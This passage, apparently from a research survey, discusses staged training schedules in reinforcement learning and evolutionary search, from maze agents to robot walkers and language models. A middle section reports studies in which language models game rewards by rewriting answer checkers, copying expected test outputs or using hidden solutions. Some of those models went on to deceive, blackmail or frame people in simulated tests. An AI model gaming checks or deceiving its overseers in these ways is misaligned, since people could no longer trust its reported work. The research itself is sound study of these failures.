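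With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests. Chests are rare in the telling scenarios, so the policy seldom gets a high return there by chance, and the estimate doesn't reflect the high return that was possible. Suppose the best possible return in a telling scenario is 3, the policy averages 1, and its best attempt so far earned 1.2. The true regret is 3 − 1 = 2, but the estimate is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. An ordinary scenario with a best attempt of 2.8 and an average of 2.2 gets an estimate of 0.6, so the program gives it priority. The faulty estimate affected ACCEL even more than prioritized level replay, apparently because ACCEL has more freedom to shape the training distribution, which gave the estimate more influence.

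Newer estimates may not solve this. Learnability and the estimate from Mead and colleagues are both zero for a scenario that the policy has never solved, so both would miss a telling maze in which the mouse had never found the cheese. But if the mouse runs into the cheese by accident 5% of the time, learnability is about 0.05, above the 0 of a mastered maze. Learnability sampling might then work well, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that no one had studied it for this purpose.

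### What regret-based training assumes

The theorem about minimax regret assumes that the generator can produce telling scenarios for the program to train on, though nobody has to identify them in advance. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls but not the cheese, so they could not turn an ordinary maze into a telling one. When the original distribution contained no telling mazes, the program learned the proxy. When the researchers also allowed edits that moved the cheese, the program learned the intended goal, even with no telling mazes in the original distribution.

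This matters for staged expansion because a designer decides both what can vary and how fast. If a robot simulator varies friction and mass but always puts the target on the same table, its scenarios can't reveal whether a policy has learned to seek the target or the table. For cases where no available scenario can tell such goals apart, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as a policy that asks an expert for help when its situation is unfamiliar.

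The other assumption is that the reward is correct in the scenarios that distinguish the intended goal from the one the policy learned. In a simulated maze, the program can compute the reward from the cheese's exact position. In many real tasks, the reward comes from a person, a test suite or another model, and it may be least reliable in unusual cases. If the scorer rewards the mouse as much for reaching the corner as for reaching the cheese, the corner-seeking policy has no measured regret, and selecting training scenarios by regret cannot correct the policy.

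*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when people train a system to be honest by evaluating its answers, it may learn to predict their verdicts instead, even if every verdict in training was right. Telling the truth and saying what the evaluators will accept earn the same reward until the evaluators make a mistake, so only a scenario in which they are wrong can show which one the system learned.

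### Goals left over from earlier stages

If scenarios that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy arrive late in training, the policy may already have learned the proxy. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides evidence that early goals persist. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in an 8 × 8 maze. Twelve agents had one stage of training and 96 had two, of 3 million steps each. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 rollouts per pair.

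The agents had never had to choose between objects in this set of experiments, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For example, if A's score is 2 and B's is 1, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained them to have. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour did.

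Agents kept their preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features that played no part in the second goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the existing preference for it also interfered with learning the second goal. For example, an agent that learns to reach red crosses and then red rings already values red when the second stage begins. That is enough to find the ring in a maze with no other object, so the agent learns to value rings much less than it otherwise would. Reversing the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

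This suggests a staged program should include telling scenarios from the beginning. If a mouse spends five stages learning that the corner is valuable, a sixth stage with cheese in varied places may have to overcome that preference. But Brown and Young replaced one goal with another at a fixed time, rather than keeping the goal constant while making mazes harder, and their second stage gave the agent little reason to abandon a shared feature. An experiment that introduced the same number of telling mazes either early or late would test the idea directly.

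### When the reward can be gamed

Language models often train on tasks where they can earn the reward without doing the work, for example by altering the program that checks their answers. Earning reward this way is called reward hacking or reward gaming. It differs from the mouse's mistake because the reward itself is wrong. But a policy that learns to game rewards in training can carry that habit into new scenarios, much as the mouse carries over its preference for the corner.

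In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which both kinds of success are easy to measure. The model receives several numbers and must combine them to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file and a second file checks the answer, but the model can edit both. It can therefore pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target to something easier, or rewriting the checker to always report success. Training rewards whatever passes the checker. The researchers separately recorded whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

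Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to game the checker. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the other six, first training them to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. As is common practice, they kept only solutions that passed the checker, but about 1.2% of these were gamed. The models still gamed almost nothing after this imitation stage, but gaming rose sharply in some of them during reinforcement learning. In the final tests, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gamed over 96% of problems, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

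A competence gate that used the checker's score would have advanced the models that gamed the checker most. A model that rewrites the checker can pass harder puzzles without solving them, so it could pass a 90% gate at every level while its ability to solve puzzles declined. This is a worse version of the problem with the corner-seeking mouse, because more practice on hard scenarios directly rewards the unwanted behaviour.

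### Why harder tasks may encourage gaming

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested whether difficulty affects gaming in models that had finished training. Five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with access to a simulated file system that contained a hidden solution and an exploitable bug. For most models and games, gaming became more common as difficulty rose. Each combination had only ten rollouts, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single rate.

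In a related experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often took several games to discover the hidden solution, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Forbidding the models from gaming the task made them do it less often but did not stop it entirely.

If gaming does rise with difficulty, reinforcement learning would probably amplify it. Suppose GRPO compares eight attempts at a problem, one of which is gamed and earns a reward of 1. On an easy problem where six of the seven honest attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.875 and the gamed attempt gets a push of +0.125. On a hard problem where every honest attempt fails, the average is 0.125 and the push is +0.875, seven times as strong. Without the gamed attempt, the hard problem would have contributed nothing to the update.

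Under this calculation, staged expansion that keeps problems within the model's reach may discourage gaming compared with training on very hard problems from the start, because honest attempts then have a chance of succeeding. But if the difficulty rises faster than the model's real ability, the advantage of gaming increases. Roth and colleagues did not train any models, so their experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

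*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers a small piece of evidence for staging. It trained a model to write stories, and used repeated phrases as a sign that the model was exploiting an insensitive judge. The repetition score was 11.51 before training, 7.52 after training with the staged method and 13.58 after training with a comparison method. But the staged method also scored stories by comparing them in pairs, which alone might explain the lower repetition.

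### How far gaming spreads

The habit of gaming can transfer to tasks that offer different opportunities for it. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with some of the tests visible to the model. They used another language model to identify solutions that merely copied the expected answers from those tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that copied answers rose from 3% before any training to 38% after both imitation and reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after imitation and 17% after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had almost always gamed its training tasks by rewriting the checker, so copying answers was a new technique.

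The identifying model's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the increases for the two Qwen2.5 models are too large to dismiss as labelling errors.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a broader test with 26 kinds of exploit. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS models on some of these made them more likely to use the others, whether or not anyone asked them to. Qwen models improved at the exploits they hadn't been trained on only when asked to game the task. A model can therefore become better at gaming tasks without becoming more inclined to do it, so a test has to measure both ability and inclination.

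Preventing the gaming habit from forming worked better than suppressing it later. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the gamed examples before the imitation stage, gaming stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method they tried. Penalising detected gaming during reinforcement learning also preserved real ability and reduced the gamed share on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Telling the model not to tamper with the tests reduced gaming quickly but damaged its ability to solve puzzles, and the stricter version of the instruction reduced real success to zero.

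Researchers agree less about whether gaming leads to other kinds of bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. As the model learned to game the tests, it became more likely to deceive or blackmail people in unrelated simulated situations. There was no such increase in runs where the model never learned to game the tests.

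By contrast, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that open models consistently learned to game their rewards but did not always develop wider problems. In one test, an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model did this in 65% of rollouts after one training run and 39% after another with the same set-up. The largest GPT-OSS model showed hardly any increase in bad behaviour when its prompt described the available exploits. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0% on the paper's main measure of misalignment after fine-tuning on gamed solutions, although an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" became more active. Whether gaming leads to wider problems seems to depend on the model and the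 details of its training.

How training presents a behaviour also affects how the model generalises from it. When Jose and Stastny added a sentence to the training prompts saying that gaming the tests was acceptable, the model still gamed them but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to game them. They then tried to achieve the same effect by first training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented gaming as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model's answers described gaming favourably and defended this view in debates, so the stage appeared to have worked. But after the model learned to game through reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A check between the two stages that tested only the model's stated views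 would have passed it.

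## Staged fitness in evolutionary search and how gradient training differs

Gradient training adjusts the weights of a single policy, whereas an evolutionary program keeps a population of candidate policies, often between 20 and 200. It runs every candidate and gives each a *fitness*, usually its average or total score. It then picks parents in the *selection* step, favouring fitter candidates. It creates the next generation by copying the parents with small random changes, called *mutations*, often after combining parts of two parents. It never calculates how changing a particular weight would affect the score.

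*Staged fitness* means scoring candidates on a set of scenarios that grows or becomes harder over the generations. It is one form of *incremental evolution*, in which the search starts on an altered version of a task and gradually moves to the real one. *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale* (Benureau and Tani, 2022) lists other forms, such as evolving parts of a controller separately or reshaping the fitness function to give smoother guidance. A new scenario changes which candidates in an evolving population have offspring, whereas in gradient training it changes the direction in which one policy's weights move.

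### A large target, then a small one

In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) evolved controllers for a robot that hung from an overhead frame and used a real camera for vision. Each candidate specified the wiring of a small neural network and the position and size of three patches of the camera image, the network's only visual inputs. Each generation had 30 candidates and took about an hour and a half to test.

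In the first stage, the robot had to approach a strip of white paper 150 cm wide. Each controller was tested in four runs of about 25 seconds, starting in the same corner but facing different ways, and its fitness was its worst score. Two populations of random controllers made little progress in 15 generations. Noise dominated their scores, so the researchers picked a promising controller by eye and filled the population with copies of it. Good controllers then appeared in fewer than ten generations.

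The second stage replaced the strip with a target only 22 cm wide and began with the twelfth generation from the first stage. The candidate that had been best at approaching the large target did very poorly on the small one, and a different member of the population did best. Within six more generations, the program produced a controller that could find the small target from widely varying starting positions. It also coped with targets that were smaller, differently shaped or in other places, although controllers had never been tested on such targets during selection.

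For comparison, Harvey and colleagues evolved controllers on the small target alone, starting from the same copies. High-scoring candidates emerged after 15 generations, compared with at most 18 for the two stages together, so staging saved no time. It did seem to produce more general controllers, as the directly evolved ones did much worse on varied versions of the task. But this was a single run, and the researchers acknowledge having too little data for a statistically significant comparison.

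They also tested several controllers on a moving target, which was out of distribution because every target used in selection had stood still. This was only a test, although Milano and Nolfi (2021) describe it in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Embodied Agents* as a third stage of evolution. The best controller tracked the target smoothly. Some others had come to rely on features of the room other than the target, so they chased spots of reflected light on the walls, much like the mouse that runs to the corner instead of the cheese.

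Gomez and Miikkulainen used a longer series of stages in *Incremental Evolution of Complex General Behavior* (1997), where a simulated predator had to catch a fleeing prey. Over the stages, the prey became faster and the predator had to wait longer before chasing it. Direct evolution on the full task tended to settle on mechanical strategies, such as moving back and forth, while staged evolution found more effective and more general behaviour. At each change of stage, the program evolved modifications to the best solution so far, which allowed even a population of nearly identical candidates to adapt to the new task.

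### How a new scenario changes the survivors

The members of a population matter when the scenarios change. For example, candidate A might be perfect on two scenarios and useless on a third, while candidate B is fairly good on all three.

| Candidate | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average of first two | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

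A wins while only the first two scenarios count, and B wins once the program adds the third, provided that B still exists. If candidates leave copies in proportion to their fitness, and we ignore mutation and luck, the ratio of Bs to As is multiplied by 0.7 each generation during the first stage. A population that starts half A and half B is 2.7% B after 10 generations. After 20 generations, a population of 100 would contain 0.08 Bs on average, so B has almost certainly died out.

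If the third scenario is added after 10 generations, B begins to recover, but the ratio now rises by only 15% per generation, so B needs about 26 generations to make up half of the population again. If the scenario is added after 20 generations, the program has to rediscover something like B by mutation. A strict competence gate therefore carries a risk in evolution that it does not carry in gradient training. Before the population passes the gate, selection may remove the candidates that the next stage needs. Harvey and colleagues were fortunate that their twelfth generation still contained a candidate that could make some progress on the small target.

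A gradient learner has only one set of weights, so if it finishes the first stage behaving like A, it has no copy of B to select later. It may not need one. If it succeeds in the third scenario even 2% of the time, the gradient from those rollouts can be used to make success more likely. It could end up with scores of 1, 1 and 0.9, better than either candidate, or it could lose some of its skill in the first two scenarios. If it never succeeds and every rollout earns the same reward, the third scenario gives it no gradient, and a population that still contained B would have a clear advantage.

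### Raising the difficulty at a fitness of 150

In *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated two-legged walkers. Each of the 192 candidates had eight numbers for leg segment sizes and 2,720 controller weights. The population cycled through five courses, spending five generations on each. One course was flat, and the others had pits, rough ground, stumps or stairs. Whenever a candidate reached a fitness of 150 on one of the four obstacle courses, that course became harder.

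The gate depends on the best candidate in the population, which may just have been lucky, since averaging each fitness over four runs still left some noise. Suppose that all 192 candidates had a true fitness of 100, and that the measured values were normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 20. The highest measured fitness would average about 155, enough to make the course harder although no candidate was ready.

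The researchers compared this schedule with evolution on flat ground alone, using ten runs of each and equal numbers of evaluations. The walkers from the gated schedule did worse on new flat courses. But they lost less fitness as the courses got harder, and they did best on the hardest unseen courses, which combined large stumps, wide pits and very rough ground. Stensby and colleagues think these walkers had sacrificed speed for caution. Even so, their fitness was fairly low on all the courses.

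This is evidence that a gated schedule can produce more robust walkers than evolution on flat ground can, but the gate may not be the reason, because the gated population also practised on four kinds of obstacle that the flat-ground population never met. A third population, evolved on all five courses at a fixed difficulty, would have shown how much the gate added.

The gated schedule also left the population with less variety in body shape than on flat ground. A walker that failed on any of the five courses was likely to be eliminated when that course came up, so the population quickly converged on a few cautious designs. Variety in bodies is hard to maintain in any case, because each controller adapts to its own body. A candidate with a new body usually does worse at first and may be eliminated before its controller can adjust.

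Benureau and Tani found that changing the task can also prevent a population from settling on a solution too early. They evolved gaits for soft robots with six tentacles. The robots started at half their adult size and grew a little each generation on a fixed schedule, regardless of performance. They reached full size after 2,000 generations and kept it for another 2,000. Over 100 runs, these populations ended with significantly better gaits than populations that had adult bodies throughout.

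In individual runs, fitness repeatedly collapsed and jumped while the robots were growing, and the researchers attribute the gain to the extra exploration that these disruptions caused. The gain probably did not come from an easy start, because a small, weak body is not obviously easier to control. The effect is not universal, as the researchers cite an earlier study by Bongard in which robots passed through four body forms over the generations and performed worse.

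Staging can also affect generalisation when the scenarios never change. *Evolution With Purpose* (Shahrzad, Gajawelli and colleagues, 2026) used evolution to fit 140-parameter models of human brain activity. Evolving all the parameters at once produced models that fitted the original data well but did not generalise to other people. Freeing the parameters in groups, within the same total budget, produced models that did generalise, even when the later groups came in random order. An order based on the brain's hierarchy was necessary only for predicting people's behavioural abilities from the models.

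### Scoring sub-tasks separately

Staged fitness is partly a response to the *bootstrap problem*, in which all candidates do equally badly and selection has no basis for preferring any of them. *Incremental Evolution of Animats' Behaviors as a Multi-objective Optimization* (Mouret and Doncieux, 2008) calls this one of the main challenges in evolving robots. An easier first stage can separate the candidates, but a designer has to know which sub-tasks to use and in what order.

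Mouret and Doncieux's alternative treats each sub-task as a separate objective. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The program favours candidates that no other candidate dominates. In the example, A is better on the first two scenarios and B on the third, so if all three count as objectives, neither dominates and both survive. If only the first two count, A dominates B.

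The method therefore protects B only if the program scores the third scenario from the beginning. This is also why the sub-tasks need no set order. The population can make progress on whichever one is currently within reach. Mouret and Doncieux used the method to evolve a controller for a simulated light-seeking robot, with eight sub-tasks.

The drawback is weaker selection. If two candidates' scores are random and independent, the chance that one dominates the other is 25% with three objectives, but only 0.8% with eight. Most candidates then count as equally good. Another way to preserve alternatives is to reward variety as an objective in itself. Mouret (2008) concludes in a doctoral thesis that variety in what candidates do is more useful for this than variety in their genes or structure.

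### Evolution strategies

One family of evolutionary methods works much like gradient training. An *evolution strategy* keeps a single central set of weights, θ. In each generation, it makes n copies with random noise added to every weight, scores them, and combines the results into an estimate of the gradient. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, give the estimate as

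g = (1/(nσ)) Σᵢ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

where εᵢ is the random noise in the i-th copy, σ its size, and E the copy's score. The program moves θ a small step along g and discards the copies.

Suppose a policy has one weight and σ is 0.1. A copy with ε = +1 scores 0.8 and a copy with ε = −1 scores 0.6. The estimate is (0.8 − 0.6) / (2 × 0.1) = 1, so the weight increases. The program can compute this from the two scores alone, without calculating how the network's output depends on the weight.

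Suppose A and B are two such copies, and the program compares each score with their average, as many versions do. On the first two scenarios, A is 0.15 above the average and B is 0.15 below it, so θ moves towards A and away from B. With the third scenario included, A is 0.05 below and B is 0.05 above, so θ moves slightly towards B. In both cases, the program discards both copies after the update. An evolution strategy therefore keeps no alternatives that could rank higher when a scenario is added, and in this respect staged fitness affects it as staged expansion affects a gradient learner.

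Milano and Nolfi tested a rule for choosing scenarios, using an evolution strategy with 40 candidates per generation. In one task, a cart had to balance two poles, starting from any of 15,625 combinations of positions and speeds. In the other, a two-legged walker had to cross five obstacles, each one of five types, giving 3,125 possible courses. The program chose scenarios at random for the first tenth of the run, then used the recent scores in each scenario to give every candidate a mixture of easy and hard ones.

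The proportion of hard scenarios depended on how the program divided up the scores. One version ran ten trials per candidate, rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, divided them at 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and so on up to 0.81, and drew one scenario from each interval, so half of the trials used scenarios with scores below 0.25.

Over ten runs per method, this version beat random selection on both tasks. A version with evenly spaced intervals, which did not favour hard scenarios, also beat random selection, because every candidate faced a mixture of similar difficulty. When scenarios are random, a poor candidate can beat a good one by drawing easier trials, and the program then moves the weights in the wrong direction. Favouring hard scenarios improved the results further. The strength of that preference made a difference in pole balancing, but no significant difference in walking.

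Milano and Nolfi's method made the full range of scenarios available from the start, with no gate, so it is not staged expansion. The final tests drew from the same range, so they show that the policies could handle varied conditions within the training distribution, but not whether they generalised beyond it. The method needs recent scores for every scenario, which becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Ten variables with five values each would give nearly 10 million scenarios.

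### POET

POET also uses an evolution strategy, but it maintains many policies at once and invents their scenarios. Wang and colleagues tested it on obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. The program starts with one flat course and one walker, and it trains each walker on its own course. It periodically creates new courses as follows:

1. A course can produce altered copies if its own walker scores at least 200 on it.
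2. The program tests that walker on each copy and keeps the copy only if the score is between 50 and 300, so that it is neither too hard nor too easy.
3. It ranks the remaining copies by how much they differ from the most similar courses, past or present, and considers the most unusual ones first.
4. It tries all the other walkers on the new course, assigns it a copy of the best one, and checks the score limits again.
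5. When there are more than 20 courses, it removes the oldest.

A walker must score 200 on a single course before new courses are added, slightly below the 230 that counts as solving it. The walker stays on its current course when this happens, so it can continue to improve there.

The program also regularly tests every walker on every other course, both as it is and after one training step there. If a walker from another course beats the course's current walker, a copy of it takes the current walker's place. About half of these comparisons led to a replacement. In one run, a walker had learned to shuffle across flat ground in a crouch. A copy of it, placed on a course with stumps, eventually learned to stand up and jump. The program then copied the upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The crouching walker scored 309 with the same amount of training.

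These transfers are selection in the ordinary sense, because whole policies compete and POET discards the loser. When Wang and colleagues turned transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest of their three categories.

The researchers also compared POET with an ordinary staged program, which started one walker on flat ground and enlarged the obstacles towards those of a target course each time the walker scored 200. The program often solved targets in the easiest of the three categories but failed to reach those in the two harder ones. A single sequence of increasing difficulty may never teach a skill that would be useful later. For example, a walker may not learn to stand up on flat ground, because crouching works well enough there.

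But this comparison favours POET in two ways. All the targets were courses that POET had already solved, and nobody tested whether POET could solve a course chosen in advance. The staged program also received only as many training steps as led directly to POET's solution, which excludes POET's training on all the other courses it maintained. A full run of POET took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or roughly 61,000 core-hours.

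POET's walkers are also specialists. Each trains on its own course, and Milano and Nolfi point out that the resulting policy may not work elsewhere. Stensby and colleagues' results fit this. They compared a version of POET with their gated schedule and found that POET's walkers did better on slightly altered versions of their training courses, while the gated schedule's walkers did better once the alterations were large enough. POET preserved more variety in body shape than either of the other methods. Their version of POET used a genetic algorithm, left out the transfers that involve a training step, and did not run long enough to produce very difficult courses, so it may understate what POET can do.

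### Differences that follow from the algorithms

Some differences between these methods follow from how they work, whatever the task.

| | Selection in a population | Evolution strategy | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | One fitness value per candidate | Fitness values of noisy copies, combined into a gradient estimate | Rewards, linked to the choices that the policy made |
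| When all scores are equal | Mutation continues without direction | No useful direction | No update, if rewards are pass or fail |
| Alternative policies | Survive if selection spares them | Discarded after each update | None, unless the program saves copies |
| Earlier skills | Disappear if the candidates that have them die out | Can be overwritten in the shared weights | Can be overwritten in the shared weights |
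| Number of legs or neurons | Mutation can change it | Needs a numerical encoding | Needs a separate method |
| Main cost | Rollouts for every candidate | Rollouts for every copy | Rollouts, plus computing and storing gradients |

The difference in signal matters most when a policy has many weights. A fitness value shows that one candidate did better than another, but not which of its thousands of weights were responsible. A gradient estimates the effect of changing each weight, so although the estimates may be noisy, the program does not have to find a good combination of changes by chance.

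When all scores are equal, neither selection nor gradient training can make directed progress, so both can benefit from an easier first stage. While scores stay equal, a population still changes through mutation and may produce a candidate that succeeds. But the weights of a gradient learner trained on pass-or-fail rewards don't change, so it has to rely on randomness in its actions to find a success.

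Evolution has an advantage for non-differentiable choices, but it is narrower than it may seem. Reinforcement learning needs a policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its weights, but it does not need a differentiable simulator or reward, so it can learn from tasks that involve collisions or failed unit tests. It has difficulty when the design itself has to change, as when Harvey and colleagues evolved the wiring of their networks. Leg lengths are an intermediate case because they are numbers, so a program could sample them from a probability distribution and adjust that distribution by reinforcement learning.

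Whether an evolution strategy or gradient training needs fewer computing resources depends on how demanding rollouts are compared with gradients. One update in POET uses 512 noisy copies of a walker, which can all run in parallel. Calculating gradients for a large language model takes a lot of memory, which an evolution strategy avoids by only running the model forwards.

### Evolution strategies and GRPO on language models

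Two studies from 2026 compare an evolution strategy directly with GRPO. Neither raises the difficulty in stages, but both measure forgetting.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared an evolution strategy with GRPO, a gradient-based method, by training two small models on four kinds of mathematical problem. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. The gap was much larger on arithmetic puzzles with Llama 3.2 1B, where GRPO reached 37.6% and the evolution strategy 15.2%. The researchers also tracked common-sense sentence completion while a Qwen model trained on the puzzles. With the evolution strategy, the model had almost stopped improving at the puzzles after about 200 updates, but its sentence completion continued to get worse, falling to about 10% below its best level.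 With GRPO, sentence completion stayed stable.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found a smaller gap in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, one after another. With 100 updates per task, the evolution strategy preserved performance on earlier tasks about as well as GRPO did. With 300 updates per task, it reached higher accuracy when the model was trained on each task alone, but clearly harmed performance on earlier tasks when the model was trained on them in sequence. The table shows the model's performance before and after the full sequence with 100 updates per task.

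| Measure | Before training | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| Distance the weights moved | 0 | 173 | 1.84 |

The evolution strategy moved the weights 94 times as far as GRPO did, but it did not cause more forgetting on every measure. The model it trained lost general knowledge and became slightly better at following instructions, while the model trained with GRPO did the reverse. The distance the weights move is therefore only a rough guide to forgetting.

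Hoy and colleagues explain the large movement as mostly a random walk. A language model has billions of weights, and changing most of them in a given direction has little effect on the current task. An evolution strategy adds noise to all of them, and with only 30 copies per update, much of that noise fails to cancel out. Their theory predicts that the square of the distance grows in proportion to

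α² d T / N

where α is the step size, d the number of weights, T the number of updates and N the number of copies. Quadrupling the number of updates should therefore double the distance. The weights had moved 87 units after the first task and 173 after the fourth, almost exactly double.

When a policy has learned all it can from a stage but has not passed the gate, GRPO makes few updates on problems that the policy always solves or always fails. An evolution strategy continues to drift, and each extra update adds to the risk of forgetting. Training with an evolution strategy should therefore move on or stop soon after progress ends, or use more copies per update. Doubling the copies would reduce the expected drift by about 29%, but would also double the rollouts.

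A direct comparison on staged scenarios would have to give both methods the same gate and the same number of rollouts, and retest every stage at the end. It should also include a population in which candidates compete to survive. The two language-model studies used only evolution strategies, which discard their copies after each update, so they could not test whether a population would keep a candidate like B until it became useful in a later stage.
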